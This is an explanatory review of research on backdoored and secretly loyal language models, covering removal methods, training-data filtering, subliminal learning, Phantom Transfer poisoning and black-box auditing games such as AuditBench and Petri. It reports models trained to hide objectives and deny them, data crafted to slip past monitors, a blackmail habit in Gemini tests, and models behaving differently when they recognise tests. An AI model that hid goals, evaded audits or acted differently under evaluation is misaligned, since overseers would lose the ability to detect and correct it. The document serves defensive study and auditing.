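Their own method needs neither the trigger nor a clean copy of the model. The defender makes six pairs of copies of the suspect model and, in each pair, trains one copy on a new made-up backdoor and the other only on clean data. Subtracting one from the other shows what learning a backdoor changes. Anything already hidden in the suspect model is in both copies, so it largely cancels out. The defender then looks for components that change in the same way across all six pairs, resets them to random values (3 percent of the relevant channels in the smaller model), and fine-tunes the model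 on about 200 clean examples.

The method did less well on the 13-billion-parameter model, where refusal backdoors still worked 26 percent of the time, down from more than 80 percent. It also only partly restored performance on a test of school mathematics, where the clean 7-billion-parameter model scored 23 percent, the poisoned one 14 percent and the treated one 18 percent.

Li and Kim's method, published in March, is one of three described in a November 2026 press report, Antipov (2026), *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* ("Your AI may be mined"). According to Antipov, the second method finds and removes the directions in an adapter's weights that carry the backdoor's influence, which cut trigger success from almost 100 percent to under 10 percent. The third steers the backdoor into a separate block during training, and the developer then switches that block off. In most tests this cut trigger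 success from 100 percent to between 0 and 10 percent, but it can't help someone who receives the model already trained.

Removing directions has also worked on models that process images. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026), the method reduced trigger success to zero in every setting. On one model, clean fine-tuning left five of six backdoors working more than 83 percent of the time. On another, fine-tuning removed a backdoor, but the model's score on its normal task fell from 84 to 9.

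### Planting a backdoor to remove one

In January 2026, Forethought asked whether a defender could train out a password-triggered loyalty without knowing the password. It suggested planting ten other passwords and training those out, in the hope that this would also remove the original loyalty. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) had already found that known backdoors planted in a compromised model cluster with the unknown one in the model's internal representations. Two studies from June 2026 tested whether removing one backdoor removes others.

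In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) tested a defence on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, each with a hidden trigger that made it comply with harmful requests. They added a second backdoor that had the same effect but used a trigger they chose, then trained the model to refuse when that trigger appeared. The success rate of the original, unknown trigger fell from 55 to 93 percent before the training to 0 to 7 percent after it. Two models kept their conversation scores, while the third, Mistral, dropped from about 4.6 to 4.1 out of ten.

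The dummy-backdoor defence seems to work because different triggers for the same payload push the model's internal activity in similar directions. The defender therefore has to guess what the attacker wanted the model to do. A dummy backdoor that made the model insult users did not reliably remove one that made it comply with harmful requests. Iwahana and colleagues suggest planting several dummies for different payloads, though this would cost more and could make the model less capable. They did not test the defence against an attacker who knows about it and designs a backdoor to work differently inside the model.

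Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, planted up to eight backdoors in each of six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and removed them one at a time. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the backdoor that switched the output to German also disabled the one for French. Clean training of the same length had no effect on any of the backdoors, so forgetting doesn't explain the result. General ability held up on standard tests. But two backdoors that made the model state a fixed sentence, such as "My name is Bob", still worked almost every time after other kinds were removed. All the triggers were strings of three rare words, and Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the models may partly have learned to ignore strings of that form. Triggers such as a date or a customer's coding style would be a harder test.

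These results are promising for simple backdoors in small models. They don't yet answer Forethought's question, because nobody in these experiments tried to remove a loyalty that lets the model choose its own actions.

Inventors tend to test their own methods under favourable conditions, which is another reason for caution. Min, Pham and colleagues (2024) observed in *CROW* that a trigger makes a model's internal activity jump between layers, and they proposed training for smoother transitions to neutralise backdoors without knowing the trigger. When others tried this, Li and Kim's refusal backdoors still worked about half the time and Iwahana's at least three quarters of the time. Those testers were promoting rival methods, which have not yet been put through the same kind of outside testing.

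### Confirming a removal

All these researchers knew the triggers, so they could count how often each one still worked. Some methods depend on knowing the trigger. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) assumes that the defender knows it and can watch the payload appear, which is realistic only after someone has found the backdoor. A buyer who doesn't know the trigger can't run this test, and on ordinary prompts a model behaves the same whether or not the backdoor has been removed.

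Knowing the likely payload helps only a little. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) studies what happens to an old backdoor when someone trains in a second one, and it has a category for cases where the old trigger sets off the new payload. A defender who planted a dummy backdoor and then looked only for the attacker's payload would miss these cases.

The buyer could apply a removal method to every model as a precaution, but that can harm clean models. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) applied one such method to a clean adapter trained to give short replies, and the average reply grew from 56 to 119 characters. It recommends screening models for suspicious behaviour first, so the buyer would still need a way to detect hidden behaviour. *Plato's Form* (2026) reports that its method leaves clean models' performance intact, so the harm may depend on the method.

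In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models by pushing the models' internal activity in a chosen direction as they ran. A direction taken from the questions behind Anthropic's sleeper-agent probes worked no better than a random one, but a direction based on the trigger did better. They also found that multiple-choice tests, a common way to check that a model still works, can miss damage to its written answers.

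Before treating the model, a buyer could plant several test backdoors with different triggers and payloads, leave some of them out of the treatment, and check whether those disappear too. The treatment is too weak if they survive, but their disappearance is evidence about the attacker's backdoor only to the extent that it resembles them. The fixed sentences that survived in Bouger's models show how a different kind of backdoor can remain. Cryptographers have proved that, for some narrow classes of model, a backdoor can be removed without first being detected, but no method tested on language models has such a guarantee.

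## Checking the training data

A buyer can't easily confirm that a hidden behaviour is gone, so it is better if the model never learns it. A developer can help prevent this by auditing the training data, which means recording where it came from, removing what looks poisoned, and keeping the rest so that someone can search it later. Much of this is ordinary bookkeeping, but filtering is harder because the datasets are so large and some poisoned data looks just like good data.

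### The steps of an audit

An audit starts with records. For text from the web, Banerjee and Aarne recommend storing a stable address and a timestamp for every item. For synthetic data, which a model writes for use in training, they recommend recording which model wrote each sample. The developer also logs every filter and every change it applies. If someone later discovers a bad batch, these records show what else came from the same source and how it was processed, though they don't detect poison themselves. The records need tamper-resistant storage as much as the data does.

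Banerjee and Aarne also want closer scrutiny of data from outside suppliers such as Scale AI, which sells labelled examples. The simplest way to do this is to quarantine purchased data until someone has checked it. Suppliers have no established way to prove that their data is clean, so Banerjee and Aarne suggest research on cryptographic guarantees and on chain-of-custody records, which would show who had handled a batch.

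The developer then filters the collection. Simple rules can discard documents that contain a listed phrase, or flag words that appear far more often than in a trusted reference collection. An AI judge is a language model that reads each document and rates how suspicious it is. It costs more to run but can respond to meaning as well as to particular words. Both methods work well against crude poison. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested them on a known backdoor dataset whose trigger was the odd word "BadMagick", and each caught every poisoned example. The word count flagged no clean examples, while the judge flagged 6 percent of them because some examples without the trigger were harmful anyway.

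An attacker may instead target the filter, by swapping in a weaker version or corrupting the data that its developers train it on. Auditors can test for this by planting canaries, which are known bad samples, and checking that the filter removes them. A few dozen canaries are too few to distinguish a filter that catches 99.9 percent of poison from a sabotaged one that catches 99 percent and so lets through ten times as much. With fifty canaries, either filter would probably catch them all. To be 95 percent confident that a filter misses no more than one in a thousand, auditors would have to plant about 3,000 canaries, and the filter would have to catch every one. Auditors also need a list of the canaries so that they can remove any that get through before training starts. Even if the filter catches them all, the test covers only the kinds of poison that the auditors thought to plant.

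### How accurate a filter would have to be

Banerjee and Aarne calculate how much a very good filter would hinder an attacker who needs 250 poisoned documents in the training data, the number that was enough to plant a backdoor in Souly's experiments. They assume 1,150 tokens per document and a model with 5 trillion parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, or 100 trillion tokens in all. If the filter catches 99.9 percent of poisoned documents, one in a thousand gets through, so the attacker must submit 250 ÷ 0.001 = 250,000 documents for 250 to get through. Those 250,000 documents contain about 288 million tokens, equal to 0.00029 percent of the training data.

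| Poison the filter catches | Documents the attacker must submit | Share of 100 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 0.00000029 percent |
| 99 percent | 25,000 | 0.000029 percent |
| 99.9 percent | 250,000 | 0.00029 percent |
| 99.99 percent | 2.5 million | 0.0029 percent |

The most important assumption is that 250 documents would still be enough. The imagined model is nearly 400 times larger than any Souly and colleagues tested. If a model of that size needs ten times as many documents, every number in the table goes up tenfold. Document length matters less. The documents they used on their largest model averaged nearly 1,700 tokens, which would raise the 0.00029 percent to 0.00042 percent.

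The calculation also assumes that every poisoned document has the same one-in-a-thousand chance of getting past the filter. An attacker who found out what the filter misses could write only that kind of document, and would again need only 250. But 250,000 documents that share a trigger are much easier to spot than 250, and a filter that compares documents with each other might catch them even if each would pass on its own. The attacker would also have to get them all onto pages that the developer collects.

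Banerjee and Aarne leave false positives out of the calculation, though they point out that real filters have plenty. A filter that wrongly flags 0.1 percent of clean text would discard 100 billion good tokens from this collection. That loss probably wouldn't hurt the model much. The bigger problem is that the developer couldn't tell from the flagged text whether anyone was attacking. Only about one flagged token in 350 would be poisoned, and at 1,150 tokens each, the flagged clean documents would number 87 million, far too many for people to read.

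Real filters may wrongly flag far more than 0.1 percent of clean data. When Draganov and colleagues ran an AI judge, given no information about the attack, on a clean dataset of short answers, it flagged 7.8 percent of them. If it flagged web text at the same rate, it would throw out nearly 8 trillion tokens.

### Tracing a behaviour to the examples that taught it

Data attribution tries to find the training examples responsible for a model's behaviour. One common approach compares gradients, which determine how far and in which direction each weight moves when the model trains on an example. Two examples with similar gradients push the model in similar directions, even if one is computer code and the other is advice on robbing a bank.

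Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, tested this on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on insecure code starts to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. They collected such answers from two misaligned models, then scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 closely matched secure code examples by how well their gradients lined up with those of the harmful answers. A randomly chosen insecure example scored higher than a randomly chosen secure one 86.5 percent of the time for a Mistral model, but only 60.4 percent of the time for a Qwen model, where guessing would give 50 percent. The link between the code and the harmful answers is real, but these scores are far too inaccurate to serve as a 99.9 percent filter.

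The method is fast enough for a full post-training dataset. Reddy and colleagues processed 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight graphics processors by computing gradients only for the network's last four blocks. They removed the 20 percent of examples whose gradients best matched those of a set of unsafe responses. Models trained on the rest largely kept their abilities, and an automated jailbreak attack succeeded against them up to 22 percent less often. Most of the team works at DatologyAI, a company that curates training data, so outside tests would be useful.

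Removing a fifth of the data is crude, but it might be acceptable for post-training, where examples are plentiful. A more basic problem with sleeper agents is that attribution needs samples of the bad behaviour to compare against, and the developer has none while the trigger stays hidden. Attribution is therefore most useful after someone has discovered a backdoor, or when the developer can guess what an attacker would want.

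### Poison with nothing to read

Filters look for suspicious content, but an attacker can sometimes influence a model through data that contains none. The best-known case is subliminal learning, which Cloud, Le and colleagues described in a 2025 paper of that name. They gave a teacher model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, though the data contained no words. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) points out that the preference passed between models derived from the same base model but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Cloud and colleagues explained this with a mathematical argument that, if two models start from the same weights, training one on the other's output tends to move it towards the other, whatever the output is about.

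A preference for owls is harmless, so Dubiński and colleagues tested whether a student model could pick up a backdoor from its teacher. Their teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. After training on number sequences that contained no names or French, the student answered in French for 23.5 percent of prompts with women's names and for none of the others. The backdoor was weak even though the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which carry much more information than the finished text. A developer who trains a new model on an older one has those probabilities, but an outsider who posts text on the web cannot supply them. Dubiński and colleagues also transferred a backdoor through text alone, with a different kind of teacher and 4.5 million sequences.

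Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it appeared when they trained a small adapter but not when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One student model mentioned wolves in 50 percent of its test answers when the prompt began with the same standard text as in training, and in 13 percent without that text. They consider subliminal learning an unstable way to transmit behaviour.

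Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found the effect even when they trained all the weights of a small model. A shared base made the effect much stronger but was not strictly necessary. When teacher and student were the same model, 97 percent of students gave the chosen animal a higher probability than any control student did, and the typical gain among them was 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and were trained on their text in a different order, the figures were 19 percent and less than one point. These models had only 160 million parameters, so the numbers may not carry over to large ones.

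Part of the signal was simply how often the teacher used each number. Tang and colleagues generated new sequences that matched only these frequencies, and the sequences kept 40 to 92 percent of the effect in the 160-million-parameter models and 5 to 36 percent in four larger models. A developer who compared the statistics of a whole dataset with those of clean output from the same model might therefore notice a difference that nobody could see in any one sequence.

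Banerjee and Aarne knew of no technique for detecting subliminal data, but some now exist. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) lists one that picks out the subliminal part of an otherwise harmless dataset and another that examines a model's average internal representation of the whole dataset. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), Hadley and Gultepe pushed a teacher model's internal activity in a chosen direction and found that the gradients of the data it generated correlated with that direction. They consider this promising for audits, although a defender would presumably have to guess which direction to look for.

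#### Inductive backdoors

A filter can also fail because the harmful part of a backdoor is absent from the data and the model infers it. Betley, Cocola and colleagues call this an inductive backdoor in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025). They fine-tuned a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film. When a prompt gave the year as 1984, when the first film is set, the model adopted the murderous goals of the Terminator in that film. The fine-tuning data contained only benevolent goals, but the model had learned about both films in pretraining. They also trained a model on biographical facts that fit Adolf Hitler, each innocuous by itself, and the model took on his persona.

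A filter can detect this kind of data if it is set up to look for the specific attack. Draganov and colleagues gave an AI judge a full description of the attack and ran it on two of Betley's datasets, where it found all the poison with almost no false alarms. A word count found all the poison in the Hitler dataset but none in the other, which was about Israeli dishes. However, a developer wouldn't normally have such a description, and an attacker could exploit an enormous number of associations.

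#### Phantom Transfer

Draganov and colleagues then built datasets that defeat even a fully informed filter. A teacher model with a hidden bias toward Catholicism, Joseph Stalin, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom gave short answers to ordinary requests, such as converting a temperature or explaining a technical term. The researchers removed every answer in which a list of patterns or an AI judge detected the target. The remaining answers looked like a dataset for teaching a model to be brief.

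Student models trained on the data still acquired the liking, including models made by a different company than the teacher model. The table shows how often OpenAI's GPT-4.1 named the target when asked for its favourite religion, leader or country, after training on answers from Google's Gemma 3. For the first column, the researchers only removed a random tenth of the data.

| Target | Random removal | AI judge told about the attack | Another model rewords every answer |
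|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64 percent | 66 percent | 44 percent |
| Reagan | 80 percent | 64 percent | 60 percent |
| Stalin | 33 percent | 22 percent | 8 percent |
| United Kingdom | 50 percent | 56 percent | 44 percent |

The word counts and the AI judges each flagged at most 6 percent of the poisoned examples, about the same rate as for clean ones. Comparing word frequencies with a clean version of the same dataset, a check that might work on number sequences, didn't help either. Even a classifier trained on real samples of the poison stopped only the Stalin attack out of four when it was used to clean the data for a smaller version of GPT-4.1. The filters also failed against the backdoor that ties the liking for Catholicism to Reagan's name.

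Phantom Transfer is difficult for an attacker in a different way from Souly's backdoor. Its success depends on the poisoned share of the data, which was 100 percent in the main experiments. No outsider could reach that share on the public web, but a corrupt supplier of post-training data might, and so might a compromised model that writes a developer's synthetic data. None of these experiments combines Souly's small quantity of poison with Phantom Transfer's harmless-looking data, and an attack that did would be much more worrying than either.

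The attack's success also varied widely between models. With Reagan as the target, it worked 96 percent of the time on one additional model and 6 percent on another. Draganov and colleagues tried to plant only a favourable opinion, not anything like flawed code, and they did not test whether human reviewers could spot what the AI judges missed.

#### Screening under pressure

*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, October 2026) reported that Claude wrote training data that passed a monitor and still misaligned a small research model. The monitor was similar to those Anthropic uses in production, and Claude had repeated attempts to get past it. Most of the data that worked hid the misaligned behaviour in fiction and role-play.

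Filters can fail even when nobody is trying to evade them. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's attempts to remove unwanted habits from its Gemini models by filtering post-training examples. Two of these habits, confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail people in a contrived test, came largely from the older model that had written the examples. For some small sets of prompts, deleting the examples didn't remove the habit, but having a different model write the answers did. Engels and Nanda still don't know which features of the data passed on the habits despite the filtering.

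### Provenance, targeted searches and trial training

If developers can't tell from an example's content whether it is safe, its origin matters more. Banerjee and Aarne advise developers to take special care with data written by the model they are training, because subliminal learning works best between copies of the same model. Forethought would allow data generated midway through training only if the developer has tracked and vetted its origin. It worries that an attacker with access to the half-trained model could tailor harmless-looking data to that model's weights.

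It still seems right to check data from models that share a base first, because a shared base makes subliminal transfer much stronger. But data from a competitor's model needs checking too, since Phantom Transfer worked between models from different companies. A developer with good records of which model wrote each example could also use the Gemini remedy and have another model answer the same prompts afresh. That might work better than rewording, which left most of the Phantom Transfer attacks working, but none of these studies tested it against a deliberate attack. Records also can't show whether the model that wrote the data was compromised. Banerjee and Aarne warn that such a model could pass a secret loyalty to its successors through synthetic data.

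Defenders can also narrow the search to specific behaviours. Banerjee and Aarne think it should be easier to find the examples behind one specified behaviour, such as insecure code or a slant towards a particular government, than to find all poisoned data, and they suggest that the list of catastrophic behaviours may be short. Forethought proposes keeping all the training data for auditors to consult after training, and letting them test for a specific hidden goal, such as loyalty to a named president.

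However, telling the AI judges the target did not help them in the Phantom Transfer experiments. A targeted search may have to measure each example's effect on the model, as gradient methods do, rather than its apparent subject. Reddy and colleagues' filtering experiment used unsafe responses from an existing dataset as its target, which shows that a defender doesn't have to catch the model misbehaving first. An auditor could write examples of a model favouring a certain politician and look for training data that pushes the model in the same direction. But Reddy and colleagues looked for general harmfulness, which may be easier to detect than a narrow loyalty.

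The most direct check is to train a small model on the suspect data and see what changes. This could reveal effects that no one would notice by reading the data, and it takes little enough compute to repeat with different parts of the data left out, which would help to locate the poison. A clean result is hard to interpret. The trial needs a realistic mixture of data, since poison like Clarke's may work only alongside clean examples. When Draganov and colleagues tried Phantom Transfer with 30 public figures on Gemma 3 models of 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, it succeeded for more of the figures as the models got larger, so a small trial model could show no effect from data that would affect a big one. For subliminal data, the trial model should also share a base model with the one the developer intends to train, or the effect may be too weak to detect.

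*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) explores cleaning a dataset without trial training, by asking a language model whether training on many examples like a given one would contribute to broad misalignment. This takes less compute than training, but it again relies on an AI judge reading the text, and Claude learned to get past such a judge in Anthropic's stress test. Trial training avoids that weakness, but it will expose a backdoor only if a test happens to include the trigger.

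## Testing a model from the outside

Anyone who tests a finished model also has to find the trigger. A customer who rents a model over the internet and never receives the weights or the training data can run only a black-box audit, which uses just the model's inputs and outputs.

The simplest method is to ask the model whether it has a hidden objective and whom it serves. An attacker can train a model to deny this, so auditors have developed methods that can get past the denial. A chat model continues text, and a conversation is text with markers showing whose turn it is. In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the answer, such as "My loyalty is to", and the model continues from there. In user-turn sampling, the auditor has the model write the user's next message, which can reveal what kind of user appeared in its training. In text completion, the auditor drops the chat format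 and has the model continue a plain document. These methods may work because concealment training mostly covers what the model writes as an assistant.

An auditor can also look for the behaviour itself by putting the model in many simulated situations and observing what it does. A person can write these simulations, but an AI agent can now play the user, invent the documents and tool results, and follow up on anything odd.

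### How many tests it takes

Suppose each test conversation has a probability p of containing the trigger. If the conversations are independent, the probability that none of n conversations contains it is (1 − p)^n. For a 95 percent chance that at least one does, this probability must fall to 0.05, which takes about 3/p conversations when p is small. If the trigger occurs in one conversation in 100,000, the auditor needs about 300,000 conversations.

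A large company could afford that many automated conversations, but p depends on both the tests and the backdoor. Tests of a coding model may often mention the year, whereas a random three-word string would match a trigger of three words picked at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 only once in 125 trillion tries.

A model may not produce the payload every time it meets the trigger. If it does so only 70 percent of the time, the number of conversations needed rises from 300,000 to about 430,000. Someone also has to notice the payload. A check that wrongly flags 1 percent of normal conversations would raise about 3,000 false alarms in 300,000 tests, and roughly three real ones.

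A public contest in February 2026 gives some idea of the difficulty. The trading firm Jane Street planted backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model, and invited people to find them. Entrants could also download the weights and inspect the models' internal activity, which gave them more information than a black-box auditor would have. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by the entrant zxsimon, describes starting with random prompts in bulk, which didn't work. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, by another entrant, tushard, relays the official results that three people found the full trigger and behaviour of one model and nobody fully identified the other two. The trigger they found was a starting board for the Game of Life, a simulation of cells on a grid.

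tushard also found something that looked much more like a sleeper agent. With no system prompt, the same model wrote login code that checked hashed passwords. When the system prompt gave the year as 2025, it wrote code that compared passwords in plain text. The years 2020, 2024 and 2030 had the same effect, but 2026 did not. Neither did the word "bananas", though "Hello." did. The effect was repeatable, but it wasn't the backdoor that Jane Street had described. An auditor who doesn't have the answer sheet could easily take an oddity like this for sabotage.

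### Blind auditing games

Researchers can measure how well an audit works by planting a behaviour in a model and asking people who don't know what it is to find it. The best-known test of this kind is described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic. They trained a model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, then trained it to exploit those flaws and hide that it was doing so.

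Four teams investigated the model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective by searching the data, trying unusual prompts and using tools that read the model's internal activity. The fourth team could only query the model from outside and did not find the objective. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* adds that direct questioning never worked in this game under realistic conditions.

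One team's failure is weak evidence against black-box audits. But the hidden objective affected many ordinary answers, so no team had to guess a rare trigger. A narrow backdoor would probably have been harder for all four teams to find.

Games with human players are also hard to repeat, because players who have learned the answer can't play again. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent and built 56 models for it to investigate. Each was a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The researchers planted each behaviour in some models through example conversations and in others through documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger form of training.

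The agent, Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right.

| What the agent could use | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5 percent |
| Chat and transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9 percent |
| Chat and prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6 percent |
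| Chat and user-turn sampling, with a helper model | 53.2 percent |
| Chat and text completion, with a helper model | 58.0 percent |

The helper model wrote a varied set of prompts and ran them all. Without the helper, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent used them badly. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never tried it. The Petri transcripts helped with some behaviours, but they also led the agent to pursue leads from the transcripts and question the model under test about a third as often.

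One of the planted behaviours resembles a backdoor triggered by the user's employer. The model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting with the model, but with a tool that had the model write user messages, it identified the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs on models with the weaker concealment training. Many of the imaginary users claimed to work at Anthropic, so the agent tested how the model treated staff of different companies.

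These gains depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Text completion succeeded in more than 80 percent of runs on models trained on documents. On models trained on example conversations and given the stronger concealment training, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. An attacker who read the study would presumably choose the second method.

*How to train your model organism* (2026), which ran an auditing agent on 163 models, also found that audit results varied with how the test model was made. For one planted bias, models that kept more of their original conversational quality revealed less about it. High scores on crude test models may therefore be weak evidence that an audit would detect a careful attacker's work.

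The success rates in *AuditBench* also give no false-positive rate, because every model has a planted behaviour and the researchers instructed the agent to identify it. A buyer would need that rate to interpret an alarm about a model that may well be clean. A stronger auditing agent might also do better than Haiku 4.5, which was already a small model when the researchers chose it.

### Petri and other automated audits

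Petri is open-source software that Anthropic released in October 2025. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK AI Security Institute made it a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that a nonprofit took over Petri's development in May 2026, when version 3.0 was released. The transfer should make results more credible to outsiders, who may hesitate to trust a company's tests of its own products.

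A Petri audit uses three models. The auditor reads a short instruction, called a seed, and invents a user, a system prompt and a situation based on it. It then talks to the target model for up to 30 turns, and can go back and try another approach if the target resists. A judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on up to 38 qualities, such as deception or flattery. The current documentation, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, lists more than 170 built-in seeds and estimates that a full run takes a few hours. Prefilling is off by default because many frontier models no longer allow it, so outside auditors of those models have lost one of the methods that worked best in *AuditBench*.

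By the formula above, 170 conversations have a 95 percent chance of including a trigger only if the trigger occurs in at least about one conversation in 57. Petri is usually used to find general bad conduct, which shows up far more often than that. Sheshadri and colleagues, who used the first version of Petri, found that its built-in seeds covered a fairly narrow set of scenarios, many of them high-stakes opportunities for sabotage. An auditor looking for a sleeper agent would have to write new seeds and have some idea of what to put in them.

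### An audit of secretly loyal models

Lamerton and Roger, in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (May 2026), tested how much such an idea helps. They planted the previously described loyalty to a politician in three sizes of Alibaba's open model Qwen-2.5, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters.

The training set had 60,237 synthetic conversations. In some, an extreme user wanted to help the politician and the model encouraged violence or sabotage. In the rest, the user either wasn't extreme or supported a different politician, and the model refused. These refusals taught the model to be selective. Without them, a 7-billion-parameter model also encouraged extreme supporters of other politicians in 19 percent of test conversations.

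The finished models showed the loyalty in about 70 percent of new conversations that met the condition. They showed it in at most 2.5 percent of conversations where the condition was absent, and at most 1 percent of conversations that involved the wrong politician. A simple backdoor with a fixed phrase and a fixed reply reached 100 percent after fewer than 1,000 training examples, so selective loyalty is evidently much harder to teach.

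Lamerton and Roger then audited the models at five levels of prior knowledge. At each level, they used five static techniques, meaning sets of prompts written in advance. These were direct questions, two kinds of prefilling, text completion and user-turn sampling. They ran each technique's ten prompts three times, which gave 30 answers per model. An AI judge flagged suspicious answers, and the researchers checked each one by hand.

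| What the auditor knew | Best technique on any model | All techniques together, smallest to largest model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Models can have hidden objectives | 0 percent | 0, 0 and 0 percent |
| 2. Models can have secret loyalties | 0 percent | 0, 0 and 0 percent |
| 3. Also the activation condition | 0 percent | 0, 0 and 0 percent |
| 4. The principal, but not the condition | 17 percent | 4.7, 3.3 and 6.0 percent |
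| 5. Both the principal and the condition | 33 percent | 4.7, 13.3 and 16.7 percent |

Knowing the condition did not help without the politician's name. Knowing only the name helped a little, and asking a direct question, the crudest technique, worked best in that case.

With only 30 answers per technique, these percentages are rough. The 17 percent is 5 answers out of 30, which is consistent with a true rate from 7 to 34 percent. Even 0 out of 30 is consistent with a true rate of up to 11 percent. Pooling the five techniques gives 150 answers per model at each level, and zero detections out of 150 is firmer evidence that the rate is below about 2 percent. A rate of 2 percent could still be enough for an auditor who asked thousands of questions and could recognise the right answer. Recognising the right answer is difficult, though. The AI judge knew exactly which loyalty to look for, yet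 only 71 of the 106 answers it flagged across all the models were confirmed by hand.

Petri did no better when the auditor lacked the name. In 20 audits per model at each level of auditor knowledge, the loyalty never appeared at the first three levels. With full knowledge, it appeared in 40 to 50 percent of audits, but the smallest model without the loyalty also gave loyal-looking answers in 70 percent of its audits, because it was easy to talk into extreme statements. An auditor with no clean copy for comparison could have accused the wrong model.

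Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger mixed the poisoned conversations with ordinary ones and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 random samples from each mixture for how concerning they were. With 12.5 percent poison, 5 of the 7 samples with the top rating were poisoned. With 6.25 percent it was 3 of 5, and with 3.125 percent it was 1 of 3. The 100 samples from the first mixture should include about 12 poisoned conversations, so the top rating probably missed more than half of them, though this hardly matters if finding one is enough to start an investigation.

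The comparison somewhat overstates how well data monitoring works, because these conversations openly encouraged violence. Phantom Transfer showed that poisoned data can look entirely innocent, and most buyers never see the training data. Diluting the poisoned data with ordinary data also made the models harder to detect from outside. Even when the auditors knew the politician's name, no static technique succeeded more than 3.3 percent of the time.

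### Models that recognise tests

The search formula assumes that the model treats a test like any other conversation. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked each model several questions about every transcript, such as whether its purpose was practical. The weakest models rated a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation 76 percent of the time. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, did so 89 percent of the time, and guessing would give 50 percent. Among each company's models, the newest did best, and companies have since released newer ones.

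Models show this ability when asked. Li and colleagues did not measure whether models consider unprompted that they might be in a test, or whether they act on that recognition, and the evidence on this is mixed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic experiment in which suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's voiced recognition of tests made it misbehave more in some cases. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark of models controlling robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of the hazardous episodes where its reasoning mentioned a possible test and in 39 percent of the others. However, recognition did not appear to influence outcomes systematically. In one episode, the model wrote that the situation was probably a test in which it should refuse, then carried out the unsafe instruction.

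These studies considered only cases where a model said it recognised a test, so they may have missed many others. Li and colleagues note that other researchers have found signs of recognition in the internal activity of open models, but a black-box auditor can't see that activity. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in roughly 9 percent of transcripts in one evaluation. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

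How models behave by default when they recognise a test matters less for sleeper agents, because an attacker can train that behaviour in. The same paper describes a 2025 experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. In Lamerton and Roger's audits, the activation condition given to Petri also included evidence that the situation was real. *ToxScreen* (2026) recovered some planted triggers under realistic conditions, but describes triggers that depend on a model's awareness of its situation as more dangerous than those made of a few words. If a backdoor activates only outside tests, and every test has the same giveaway, then the probability p that a test activates it is zero, and running more tests doesn't help.

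Auditors have responded by making tests more realistic. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a filter that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages, and improved the seeds by hand. Together, these changes cut the rate at which Claude models said they were being tested by a median of 47.3 percent. But the opportunities for misbehaviour became so subtle that some models missed them.

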